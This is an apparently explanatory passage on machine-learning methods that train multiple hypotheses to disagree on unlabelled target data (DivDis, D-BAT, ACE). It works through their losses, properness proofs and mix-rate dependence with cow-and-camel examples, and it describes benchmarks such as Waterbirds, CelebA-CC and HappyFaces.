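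A training step takes about twice as much compute as in ordinary training, because the network processes a batch of target images as well as a batch of source images. Adding a head takes very little extra compute.

### Why independence rather than opposition

Lee and colleagues decided against the simpler method of rewarding the heads for giving different labels, because two hypotheses can disagree about every image and still use the same feature. Suppose one head labels grass "cow" and sand "camel", and another head does the opposite on the target images. They disagree about every one of those images, but both use only the ground to choose a label.

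Minimizing mutual information does not favor two heads that always give opposite answers. If one head's answer is "cow", the other's must be "camel", so their mutual information is as high as for two identical heads. Independent heads still disagree on half of the images if each predicts "cow" for half of them.

High mutual information can be a sign that two heads use the same feature, but this reasoning doesn't establish that heads using different features will have low mutual information. The animal and background classifiers are independent only if animals and backgrounds are unrelated in the target data. If most of the target camels also stand on sand, even the ideal pair has some mutual information, and the loss will push the heads away from that pair.

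### The D-BAT bound

D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) rewards hypotheses for giving different labels to the same input. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) arrive at it in *Agree to Disagree* by asking how badly an ordinarily trained model could do on the target data.

Let $\mathcal{L}_T(h,h')$ be the expected loss on the target data when one scores the predictions of $h$ against the labels of $h'$. In the simplest case, this is the share of target images on which the two disagree. Let $h_1$ be the trained model and $h^*$ the correct labelling. Pagliardini and colleagues assume that $h^*$ fits the source data too, so that it belongs to the training-consistent set $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$. Its distance from $h_1$ can then be no greater than that of the most distant member of the set:

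$$\mathcal{L}_T(h_1,h^*)\;\le\;\max_{h\in\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}}\mathcal{L}_T(h_1,h).$$

A developer wants to know the left-hand side but can't calculate it without target labels. Estimating the right-hand side requires only source labels, to check that $h$ fits, and unlabelled target images, to count disagreements. If the most different hypothesis that fits the source data disagrees with the background classifier on 30% of target images, the background classifier is wrong on at most 30% of them.

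The right-hand side is a version of "discrepancy", a quantity from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how to make a model trained on one kind of data work on another. The standard definition takes the maximum over all available functions. Restricting the maximum to functions that fit the source data gives a tighter bound.

D-BAT trains a new model to be this most distant hypothesis. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that if the learned hypotheses are as spread out as possible, the correct one can't be very far from all of them. But with two hypotheses, the guarantee is weak. If they disagree on every target image and there are only two labels, exactly one of them is right about each image, so the better one is right on at least half, which is no better than random guessing would do on average. D-BAT can do better only if the hypotheses a network learns when trained to disagree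 are close to ones that people find meaningful, which the bound doesn't ensure.

### The agreement term

To turn the bound into a training loss, Pagliardini and colleagues minimise agreement instead of maximising disagreement, and replace the strict requirement to fit the source data with a penalty for not fitting it. The new model is

$$h_2=\arg\min_{h}\;\mathcal{L}_S(h)+\alpha\,\mathcal{A}_T(h_1,h),$$

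where $\mathcal{L}_S$ is the usual loss on the source data, $\mathcal{A}_T$ is the average agreement on the target data and $\alpha$ is a weight. For one target image $x$ and two labels, 0 and 1, the agreement is

$$\mathcal{A}_x(h_1,h_2)=-\log\Big(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)}+p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\Big),$$

where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance of getting different labels if one draws a label at random from each model's prediction.

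Suppose the existing model gives a 90% probability that a picture shows a cow and 10% that it shows a camel. If the new model gives the same probabilities, the bracket is $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$ and the agreement term is 1.71. If the new model gives 90% to camel instead, the bracket is 0.82 and the term falls to 0.20. If the existing model gives each animal 50%, the bracket is 0.5 whatever the new model predicts, so the picture has no effect on the new model.

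With more than two labels, Pagliardini and colleagues take the label to which one of the models assigns the highest probability and group all the others as "not that label", so the same formula applies.

Minimising a loss that is convenient for training can fail to maximise disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) found this problem in existing losses and proposes the alternative $-\log(1-p_2^{(y)})$, where $y$ is the label the new model should avoid. It proves that when this term is combined with cross-entropy to enforce agreement on the source data, an ideal learner that minimises the loss also achieves the greatest true discrepancy. If the existing model assigns probability 1 to $y$, D-BAT's agreement term reduces to this expression. The proof therefore gives some support to D-BAT's formula when the existing model is confident, but doesn't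 cover cases where it is less certain.

### One model after another

The bound treats the two models symmetrically, so one could train them together. Pagliardini and colleagues tried this and found that training was unstable and tended to lose the simplest solution. On a two-dimensional example, training in sequence gave two different, simple models, while joint training gave two different models that appeared more complex. They wanted to keep the simplest model because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious, and sometimes the simple feature is the right one.

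D-BAT therefore trains the first model normally and then freezes it. The second model starts from random weights and learns to fit the same source data while disagreeing with the first on the target data. A third would have to disagree with both, using the average of the two agreement terms. Simplicity bias helps here because, if ordinary training reliably produces the background classifier, the second model has a clear hypothesis to disagree with.

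Each model is a complete network with its own weights, so producing five hypotheses requires training five networks. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, cite this kind of heavy computation as a reason to look for other ways of training models to disagree. DivDis avoids most of the extra computation by sharing one backbone across its hypotheses.

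The order of training and the definition of disagreement are separate choices. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a version of DivDis that trains one hypothesis at a time, to compare the two definitions of disagreement without changing anything else.

D-BAT can also be used to flag unfamiliar images, which requires no choice between hypotheses. When the models disagree about an image, their average prediction is close to 50%, and this can serve as a warning. Pagliardini and colleagues trained pairs of models to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with other digits as target data, and then tested them on artificial blends of a zero and a one. Pairs from ordinary training were uncertain only about images near the boundary between the classes, while D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about strange images far from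 it.

### What the theorem assumes

The hope is that a model which has to disagree with a background classifier will turn to the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this happens in a small idealised case. An image has two features with two values each, a simple one $c$ (they suggest colour) and another one $s$ (shape). The theorem, their Theorem 3.1, makes three assumptions:

- In the source data, both features always match the label, so $c=s=y$, and the two labels are equally common.
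- The first model has learned to use only the simple feature, so that it gives label 1 with probability $c$.
- The target data contain the features in combinations that do not occur in the source data.

Under these assumptions, the model that minimises the D-BAT loss gives label 1 with probability $s$. It uses the other feature and ignores the simple one.

The proof is short enough to work through using cows and camels. If a classifier can use only the animal and the ground, there are four kinds of image. The source labels give the answer for two of them, and each of the other two can be labelled either way, so four hypotheses fit the source data.

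| Hypothesis | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by animal | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Goes by background | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| "Cow" if there is a cow or grass | cow | camel | cow | cow |
| "Cow" only if there is a cow and grass | cow | camel | camel | camel |

Suppose the first model classifies images by background, and the target data consist of cows on sand and camels on grass. A model that disagrees with it on every target image must label the cows "cow" and the camels "camel". Of the four, only the animal classifier does this.

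The result depends mostly on the assumption about the target data. Without cows on sand or camels on grass, the last two columns of the table would be missing and the four hypotheses would be identical. Pagliardini and colleagues call the new combinations "counterfactual correlations" and expect D-BAT to find a variety of features as long as the unlabelled data are diverse enough to contain them. Their proof uses only the new combinations, but the theorem's description of the target data, read literally, would also allow some images of the old kinds, which complicate the result.

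The unlabelled images can be useful even if they don't show cows or camels. Pagliardini and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises the African crowned crane by its spiky crest. If the unlabelled data include a porcupine, this model will call it a crane because of its quills. A second model that has to disagree about the porcupine can't rely on spikes, and might learn to use the crane's beak and red throat instead. In one experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on a task about cars and trucks, using unlabelled images of digits stacked on frogs, cats and other things, and still got some improvement over ordinary training.

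They also tried to create target data by altering source examples slightly until the two models disagreed about them. This worked for points on a plane but not for images, because an alteration too small to notice can change a deep network's output. Two models can therefore disagree about altered images without using different features.

D-BAT also depends on its assumption about the first model. Suppose ordinary training returns the last hypothesis in the table, which labels an image "cow" only when it contains both a cow and grass. It labels every target image a camel, so a model that disagrees with it everywhere has to label every target image a cow, which is the third hypothesis. D-BAT would end up with two mixtures of the features, each wrong about half of the target images, and no animal classifier. Daniels and colleagues describe the same weakness more generally. When a network has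 no strong bias towards one of the concepts, its default boundary tends to split the disputed images, and D-BAT then does poorly.

### The two losses on 100 images

Suppose the target set has 100 images, 25 of each kind, so that old and new combinations are equally common. One head classifies images by background. The other could be the animal classifier, a copy of the background classifier, or its exact opposite.

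When the background and animal heads are fully confident, their mutual information is zero, even though they agree on 50 of the 100 images. Both predict "cow" for the 25 cows on grass and "camel" for the 25 camels on sand. For the 25 cows on sand, the background head predicts "camel" and the animal head predicts "cow". For the 25 camels on grass, these predictions are swapped. Each of the four combinations of predictions therefore has a share of 0.25. Each head predicts "cow" half the time, and $0.5\times0.5$ is also 0.25, so every logarithm in the sum is $\ln 1=0$.

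For the background head and its opposite, only two combinations of answers occur, each with a share of 0.5. The sum is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.25}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.25}=\ln 2\approx0.69.$$

Two identical heads also produce only two combinations of answers, each with a share of 0.5, so they get the same value, which is the highest possible for two labels.

D-BAT's agreement term is infinite when two fully confident heads agree, so it is easier to calculate for heads that are 99% sure of every answer. Each image they agree on then adds $-\ln(2\times0.99\times0.01)\approx3.92$, and each image they disagree on adds $-\ln(0.99^2+0.01^2)\approx0.02$.

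| Pair of heads | Images on which they disagree | Mutual information (DivDis) | Average agreement term (D-BAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and animal | 50 | 0 | 1.97 |
| Background and its opposite | 100 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Background and a copy | 0 | 0.69 | 3.92 |

All the heads in the table predict "cow" for half of the images, so DivDis's regulariser makes no difference. DivDis gives its lowest loss to the animal and background pair, and its loss for the opposite is no lower than for a copy. D-BAT gives its lowest loss to the opposite, and its loss for the animal classifier is about halfway between its losses for the opposite and the copy.

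These figures cover only the target terms, and the source labels can change the outcome for D-BAT. The opposite of the background classifier labels a cow on grass as a camel, but the source data also contains cows on grass, labelled "cow". If the new model cannot distinguish source photographs of cows on grass from target ones, it has to classify both the same way, so a model that is the opposite of the background classifier gets every source photograph wrong.

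How this conflict turns out depends on $\alpha$. Let $p$ be the probability that the new model gives to the correct label on images of the old kinds, and suppose that the background model is fully confident. All of the source images and half of the target images are of the old kinds. On the other half of the target images, the new model can disagree at no cost by going by the animal. What remains of the loss is

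$$-\ln p-\frac{\alpha}{2}\ln(1-p),$$

and it is lowest at $p=1/(1+\alpha/2)$. With $\alpha=0.1$ the new model is 95% sure that a cow on grass is a cow. With $\alpha=1$ it is only 67% sure, and above $\alpha=2$ it would rather call it a camel. For smaller weights, then, D-BAT still arrives at the animal classifier, but with less confidence about perfectly ordinary cows.

Benoit and colleagues prove for points in a square that, when old and new combinations are balanced, the sequential version of DivDis recovers the correct boundary and D-BAT returns the exact opposite of the first model. In their setup, however, this opposite mislabels every source point, so it doesn't fit the training data. The proof is better read as a description of what D-BAT's target term rewards than of what the full loss must produce. They report that the classifiers they trained behaved as the proof predicts, which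 could happen if the disagreement term had enough weight.

Pagliardini and colleagues have a mirror-image objection to DivDis. If the target data contain only cows on sand and camels on grass, the animal classifier is the opposite of the background classifier on every target image. Their mutual information is then at its maximum, so DivDis, which minimises mutual information, rejects the pair it should find. They tested this by running the DivDis code on points in a square. Minimising mutual information produced a diagonal boundary that mixed the two coordinates, while maximising disagreement produced the correct one. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong measure in theory.

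But they sampled target points only from the two quarters of the square that were missing from the source data, whereas Lee and colleagues' target data covered all four. Each objection is sound for the target data its proponents had in mind, but neither shows that one measure is better in general. A developer with unlabelled images may not know which kind of target data they have.

Pagliardini and colleagues' practical objection is harder to dismiss. D-BAT's agreement term is an average over single images, so a small batch gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of it. Mutual information depends on proportions across the whole target set. A batch of two images, one cow on grass and one camel on sand, would give the animal and background heads a mutual information of $\ln 2$, although they are independent over all 100 images. Larger batches reduce the error, but Lee and colleagues suggest smaller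 ones to save time and memory, which makes the estimate worse.

### Telling source from target

The source labels stopped D-BAT from learning the opposite of the background classifier only because the new model could not distinguish source images from target images. In real datasets, the two are often easy to tell apart. Suppose that all the target photographs came from a newer camera and are slightly sharper. The new model can then classify the blurrier photographs by their background and apply the reverse rule to the sharper ones. Without using the animal at all, it labels every source photograph correctly, disagrees with the background classifier about every target photograph, and brings both parts of the D-BAT loss to zero.

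Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their method fails to produce diverse hypotheses when differentiating the source data from the target data "is easier than learning to utilize diverse features". A badly chosen target set can therefore replace the old shortcut with a new one.

This is the pair of opposites that Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid, and DivDis penalises it. But a model that recognises the camera can still satisfy DivDis if one head sorts the sharp photographs by the colour of the sky, or by anything else that is unrelated to the ground and divides them into suitable proportions. That head can still label the source photographs by the ground alone. Both losses depend only on the labels that the heads produce, so neither can ensure that a head applies the same concept to source and target images.

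Large networks are more exposed to the problem because they can memorise a target set and disagree about it image by image. Pagliardini and colleagues give this as one reason their best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 down to one millionth, with larger networks needing smaller values. The other reason is that when the target data closely resemble the source data, the first model may already be right about most of them, and strong pressure to disagree then forces the second model into errors. They chose $\alpha$ by accuracy on labelled validation images. For Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, those images came from the same distribution as the target data, so limiting the shortcut required target labels even before anyone chose between the hypotheses.

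## How much the hypotheses should disagree: ACE and the mix rate

Cows seldom stand on sand, so a realistic set of new photographs would contain only a few that do. Suppose the 100 target images are 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass, instead of 25 of each. The correct pair of heads, one for the animal and one for the background, now agree on 90 images. Their mutual information used to be zero, but now it is

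$$0.9\ln\frac{0.45}{0.25}+0.1\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25}\approx0.37$$

nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. DivDis therefore penalises the right answer. It would prefer a second head that went by the animal but mislabelled 20 of the cows on grass and 20 of the camels on sand. That head would disagree with the background head on exactly half of the images, which brings the mutual information to zero, although it would be right about only 60 of them.

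D-BAT penalises the correct pair on all 90 images where the two heads agree. For heads that are 99% sure of every answer, the average agreement term rises from 1.97 to 3.53. The source labels still counteract this penalty, but less than before. With a weight of $\alpha=1$, the total loss is lowest when the second model is 53% sure that a cow on grass is a cow, down from 67%.

### The mix rate

The mix rate is the share of target images on which the candidate concepts disagree. It was 0.5 in the original example and is 0.1 in the new one. Daniels and colleagues define it for any number of concepts $C_1,\dots,C_F$ that label each image 0 or 1. A disagreement group is a combination of labels in which at least two concepts differ. Two concepts have two such groups, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which here are the cows on sand and the camels on grass. With $F$ concepts there are $2^F-2$, because only "all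 0" and "all 1" contain no disagreement. If $\mathcal{G}'$ is the set of these groups, the mix rate is

$$r=\Pr_{x\sim T}\big[(C_1(x),\dots,C_F(x))\in\mathcal{G}'\big],$$

and each group $g$ has its own rate $r_g$, the share of target images that belong to it.

Other papers use similar terms for different quantities. The "spurious ratio" in Benoit and colleagues is one minus the mix rate, and the "mix ratio" in Lee and colleagues describes the source data.

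DivDis and D-BAT each work best at one mix rate. Benoit and colleagues calculated, for points in a square, how far the boundary learned by sequential DivDis tilts from the correct one. The tilt is 45 degrees at a mix rate of 1, about 34 degrees at 0.75, and zero only at 0.5. They suggested that developers could estimate the rate and combine the two losses accordingly, or collect unlabelled data with a suitable rate. ACE, published two years later, has the developer state a minimum rate instead.

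### How ACE works

ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Its heads usually share a backbone and train together, as in DivDis, and each learns the source labels in the ordinary way. The developer also supplies a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate. ACE trains the heads to disagree on that share of the target images and applies no target loss to the rest. Each training step has four parts:

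1. For every target image $x$ and disagreement group $g$, the program calculates how likely the image is to belong to the group, according to the current heads. It multiplies the probabilities that the heads give to the group's labels, $p^g(x)=\prod_j p_j(c^g_j\mid x)$, where $c^g_j$ is the label that head $j$ gives in group $g$.
2. For each group, it selects the $k_g=\lfloor N_T\,\bar r_g\rfloor$ images with the highest scores, where $N_T$ is the number of target images and $\bar r_g$ is the lower bound for that group. By default it divides $\bar r$ equally between the groups.
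3. It treats the group's labels as correct for the selected images and adjusts the heads to reduce the source loss plus

$$\mathcal{L}_T=\sum_{g}\frac{\lambda_g}{k_g}\sum_{i\in\text{top}_g}\sum_{j}-\ln p_j(c^g_j\mid x_i),$$

where $\text{top}_g$ is the set of selected images and $\lambda_g$ is a weight.

4. It scores the images again with the adjusted heads and repeats the process.

Suppose that early in training the first head gives an image of a cow on sand a 60% chance of being a cow, and the second head gives it 45%. The score for "first head cow, second head camel" is $0.6\times0.55=0.33$. If both heads are 95% sure that a cow on grass is a cow, that image scores only $0.95\times0.05\approx0.05$. The program selects the cow on sand and trains the first head towards "cow" and the second towards "camel", which raises that image's score next time. Repeating this can turn small differences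 from the heads' random starting weights into two separate concepts.

Early selections are unreliable, so the program raises the bound $\bar r$ linearly from zero to its final value, increasing it after each pass through the training data. Daniels and colleagues found that this schedule helped a great deal when the final value was 0.5 and the true mix rate was low, but only slightly when the final value was 0.1.

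The loss is also lower when the heads are confident. Two heads that give every target image a 50% chance of being a cow satisfy DivDis, but under ACE they incur a loss of $2\ln2\approx1.39$ for each selected image. Training towards definite labels moves a head's boundary into regions with few images. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in such regions too. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. The assumption is reasonable for cows and camels, since few animals are halfway between them, but less so for concepts like "tall", where the data has no gap.

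Using definite labels as targets also keeps training stable when the heads learn together. Unlike D-BAT, ACE therefore doesn't need a first model that has already learned to rely on the background.

### Lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.5

If 100 images include 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass, and the lower bound is 0.1, the program selects five images for each group. If the heads have learned the correct concepts, these are exactly the disputed images, and the loss is almost zero. The heads can agree on the other 90 without penalty.

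With a bound of 0.5, the program selects 25 images for each group, although only 5 belong there. It then trains the heads to disagree about 20 cows on grass and 20 camels on sand. If the heads have the right concepts and predict them with 99% confidence, each of these 40 images adds about 4.6 to the loss.

The table shows the target loss of the correct pair at three mix rates. The two disagreement groups are equal in size, and all weights are 1. The heads are fully confident in the DivDis column and 99% confident in the others. In those columns, the lowest possible losses are about 0.02 for D-BAT and 0.04 for ACE.

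| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

### Three proofs about the right answer

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no answer scores better than the true one. Here, a loss is proper if a pair of heads that reproduces both concepts with certainty achieves the lowest possible value. For two concepts, Daniels and colleagues prove when each of the three target losses is proper.

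DivDis is proper only when the mix rate equals the rate at which independent concepts would disagree. Some pair of heads can always bring the mutual information down to zero, its lowest possible value, so the correct pair achieves the minimum only if the two concepts are independent. If they assign label 1 to shares $a$ and $b$ of the target images, independent concepts disagree at the rate

$$r^*=a(1-b)+(1-a)b.$$

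The converse also holds, because the actual mix rate $r$ is $r^*$ minus twice the covariance of the two labels. If $r=r^*$, the covariance is zero, and two binary variables with zero covariance are independent. When both concepts split the images evenly, $r^*=0.5$.

D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 1, where the concepts disagree on every image. Its average agreement term reaches its minimum of zero only if the heads are certain to differ on every image, and the correct pair of heads does this only at that mix rate.

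ACE is proper whenever the lower bound for each group is no higher than the group's true rate. Each group then contains at least $k_g$ images. The correct heads give the group's images a score of 1 and all others a score of 0, so the program selects only images from the group and the loss is zero. If a bound is too high, the program has to select an image from outside the group. At least one of the correct heads gives a different label a probability of 1 for that image, so the loss can't be zero.

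These proofs compare the correct pair with every possible set of predictions. A network that can't distinguish source images from target images can produce only some of those sets, and the source labels can then keep it close to the right concepts even with an improper loss, as they do for D-BAT when $\alpha$ is small.

The proof for ACE also assumes that the program selects from the whole target set, but in practice it selects from small batches. In the image experiments a batch had 64 target images, so a bound of 0.05 per group meant selecting three images for each. If 5% of all target images are cows on sand, the bound holds for the target set, but it fails in the roughly 37% of random batches that contain fewer than three of them. A lower bound would leave some margin but give the heads fewer examples to learn from.

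### Why a proper loss can still find the wrong concepts

Ordinary training is also proper, because the correct pair achieves the lowest source loss. But two copies of the background classifier achieve it too. Daniels and colleagues accept that being proper is "necessary but not sufficient". It guarantees that the right answer is among the best-scoring ones, but many wrong answers may score just as well.

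ACE allows a very large number of wrong labellings of the 100 images. Suppose the first head classifies by background and labels 50 images "cow" and 50 "camel". With a bound of 0.1, a second head reaches zero target loss if it confidently reverses any five labels of each kind. There are about 4.5 trillion ways to choose those ten images, and only one gives the animal classifier. Most of the others match no concept a person would recognise, but a flexible network could fit some of them using details unrelated to the animal, such as the greater sharpness of photographs from the newer camera. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding a penalty for representing source and target images differently.

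The network's inductive bias favours the animal classifier, and so does the way ACE starts from images on which the heads already disagree. If the animal is one of the easiest features to extract after the background, the heads will probably differ first on cows in deserts. The proofs do not cover this part of the method, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### Testing the methods at different mix rates

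Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets, each with two completely correlated concepts. Three were simple: points on a grid, digits joined to pictures of clothes, and digits joined to pictures of vehicles. The other three were more realistic, and the "CC" in their names stands for complete correlation. Waterbirds-CC is a version of Waterbirds. CelebA-CC has celebrities whose hair colour matches their gender in the source data. MultiNLI-CC-Binary has pairs of sentences in which negation words go with contradictions.

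They set the mix rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and trained with three random seeds in each case. They measured how accurately the two heads reproduced *both* concepts, using test labels to match heads to concepts, and reported the gain over ordinary training. Averaged over the datasets, the results mostly followed the proofs:

- ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1.
- ACE with a bound of 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but poorly below its bound.
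- DivDis had its own best results at 0.5, and D-BAT at 1.

ACE with a bound of 0.1 is proper at all five mix rates, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose, which shows the limits of the theory. A low bound is safe, but at a mix rate of 1 it constrains the heads on only a tenth of the disputed images, and their predictions on the rest depend on the network's inductive bias.

ACE also needs some information about how the disagreement is divided. In CelebA-CC, the dark-haired women in the target data outnumber the blond men by about 49 to 1. At a mix rate of 0.1, blond men make up 0.2% of the images, but splitting the bound equally means assuming they make up 5%. For the three realistic datasets, Daniels and colleagues therefore used a variant that selects the most likely disagreements from all groups together. By the same reasoning as in their proof, this variant is proper if the total bound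 holds. They report that the choice of variant had a significant effect, with separate groups working better on the balanced datasets and combined groups on the unbalanced ones. A developer who doesn't know the balance could easily choose the wrong variant.

The default split also limits the number of heads. Six heads have 62 disagreement groups, so with a bound of 0.5 and batches of 64 images, $k_g$ rounds down to zero and the target loss disappears. All of these experiments used two heads.

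D-BAT trains its models one at a time, so Daniels and colleagues gave each model half the batch size and half the training epochs. They attribute D-BAT's low median accuracy to datasets in which neither concept is much simpler than the other, but the shorter training may also have contributed. For all methods, they kept the loss weights chosen at each dataset's default mix rate, usually close to 0.5, after early experiments showed that the best settings varied little.

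The research also involves a commercial interest, since the paper marks ACE as patent pending and Aligned AI, where Armstrong and Gorman work, partly funded the research. The National Institute on Aging also supported it.

The finding that DivDis and D-BAT depend on the mix rate doesn't rest on this paper alone. Benoit and colleagues, at a Swiss university and IBM, had already found it using digits joined to vehicles or clothes. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from each method's best rate, and choosing the best loss weight for each rate did not make up for the fall. The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, where they measured average accuracy at recognising hair colour:

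| Mix rate | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Both methods did best at the expected rate, but the difference between rates of 0.5 and 1 was less than two points. The large drop at a rate of zero is unavoidable, because the concepts always coincide in those target data. An unsuitable mix rate therefore seems to matter a lot on some datasets and very little on others.

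### Estimating the mix rate

A developer who knows the application well may be able to guess a lower bound on the mix rate. Otherwise, Daniels and colleagues propose inferring it from the validation loss, the loss on source and target images held back from training. ACE averages its target loss over the selected images in each group, so losses for different bounds should be comparable. In theory, the loss stays roughly level while the bound is below the true mix rate and rises once the bound exceeds it. With the correct heads in the 100-image example, the loss is about 0.04 for bounds up to 0.1 and 4.64 at a bound of 0.2.

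They tested this on four image datasets by running ACE with many combinations of total bound and smallest group bound and estimating how the validation loss varied between them. The loss was a very strong signal on the two datasets of joined images and a moderately strong one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

It is hard to decide how large a rise should count. Their rule picks the highest bound whose loss is still within a 20% threshold. They describe this threshold in one place as the 20th percentile and in another as 20% of the range, which can give different answers. They say that they chose it ad hoc, knowing the true mix rates and the test results, and that the procedure needs many training runs. The experiment therefore shows that the validation loss contains information about the mix rate, but it doesn't yet show that a developer without target labels could recover the rate.

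The method could also fail without warning. If the heads learn an unrelated difference between photographs that also appears in the held-out images, they can keep disagreeing as the bound rises. The validation loss would then stay low, and the developer would overestimate the mix rate.

### Tuning without target labels

Developers also have to choose the weights in the loss and decide when to stop training. If they need target labels to do this, the method requires more human input than the few labels used to select a hypothesis.

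Lee and colleagues argue that DivDis needs only source labels. They trained it on Waterbirds with a range of values for its two target weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and measured average accuracy on the source data and on the target data, as well as accuracy on the worst group of target images. The three measures rose and fell together, so the settings with the best source accuracy were also close to the best for the worst group. They saw a similar pattern on CelebA.

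Daniels and colleagues reply that this relationship should not hold when the correlation is complete, because a background classifier then has perfect source accuracy. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't contradict what Lee and colleagues observed. Lee and colleagues used the standard version of Waterbirds, in which 240 of the 4,795 training photographs show a bird against the "wrong" background, so source accuracy could give some indication of which feature a head was using.

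Even under a complete correlation, source accuracy may help detect when pressure to disagree has damaged the heads' fit to the labels. This would explain what Daniels and colleagues found when they compared validation losses with test results on five completely correlated datasets. Lower source loss tended to accompany higher test accuracy for D-BAT, which easily disagrees too much. It had almost no relationship with test accuracy for DivDis, and it tended to accompany lower test accuracy for ACE.

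Daniels and colleagues recommend using the total validation loss instead, which adds the loss on unlabelled target images. For ACE, it predicted test accuracy almost perfectly. For DivDis and D-BAT, how well it predicted accuracy depended on the mix rate, as expected, since their losses are proper at only one rate. Daniels and colleagues concede that the criterion is less principled for these two methods, because it gives the target term a weight of 1. They still used it to choose the loss weights for all three methods in the sweep, which probably favoured ACE.

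This way of tuning ACE requires no target labels, but it depends on the lower bound. If the bound is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.1, validation loss is lowest for the settings that best make the heads disagree about ordinary cows.

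## Benchmarks for concept extrapolation and what the methods score

Designers of concept extrapolation benchmarks choose two features, such as an animal and its background, because researchers can check whether a method has found both only if they already know that both fit the labels. The features always occur together in the source data, so either one predicts the label, but they vary separately in the target data. The designers keep a test set with labels for both features, which researchers use to check which features each hypothesis uses.

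### Joined pictures, birds, faces and sentences

The simplest benchmarks join two small pictures into one image. Lee and colleagues reused the task in which zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks, and treated the vehicle as the intended feature. Their target images pair digits and vehicles at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit classifies half of them correctly, the same as guessing. Pagliardini and colleagues made one version with coats and dresses instead of vehicles, and another in which each digit has its own colour in the source data but a random colour in the test data.

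Waterbirds, which a team led by Shiori Sagawa made by pasting birds onto land and water backgrounds, looks more like real photography. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which uses the dataset for another purpose, the training data are 73% landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water, 4% landbirds on water and 1% waterbirds on land. To make Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues removed the last two groups from the training data. They used the original validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, as unlabelled target data.

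The usual score is worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. On a balanced test set, a perfect background classifier has an average accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it gets every waterbird on land wrong. Average accuracy can hide such failures when the group is small. Waterbirds on land make up about a tenth of the target images, so mislabeling half of them lowers average accuracy by only about five points.

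CelebA contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled for 40 attributes. The name CelebA-CC covers several tasks. Lee and colleagues correlated pairs such as "mouth slightly open" with "wearing lipstick", and "attractive" with "smiling". Daniels and colleagues correlated hair colour with gender, as in the standard version of the benchmark. The two papers' CelebA-CC scores are therefore not comparable.

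MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the original data, contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A classifier could learn to look for these words, and would then mislabel a pair such as "The shop sold everything it had" and "The shop had nothing left" as a contradiction. Lee and colleagues kept all three labels in MultiNLI-CC, but the presence or absence of a negation word can't distinguish three labels, so the shortcut alone can't fit the source data completely. Daniels and colleagues merged entailment and neutral into one label. In their source data, every contradiction contains a negation word and no other pair does, so the shortcut fits completely.

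### HappyFaces

Aligned AI released its own benchmark, HappyFaces, in 2022. Each image shows a face that is either smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always appear with "HAPPY" and the others with "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations, and the validation set has equal numbers of each. Aligned AI also held back a test set.

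A method has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. The announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, treats neither as the correct one, since a developer might want to recognise emotions or to extract text from pictures, and the labels fit both purposes. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the usual score measures only how well a method classifies the bird.

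Aligned AI calls images whose word and expression conflict "cross type". It set two measures of success, both based on the mix rate:

- The lowest mix rate at which both classifiers label more than 90% of the test images correctly.
- The average performance for mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that perfect performance scores 1.

The useful part of the scale starts at 0.75, because two copies of the word classifier score that much by getting all of the words and half of the expressions right. Two classifiers that label the ordinary images correctly and guess on the cross-type ones also score 0.75. A perfect average is unrealistic, because at a mix rate of zero the images contain nothing that separates the two features.

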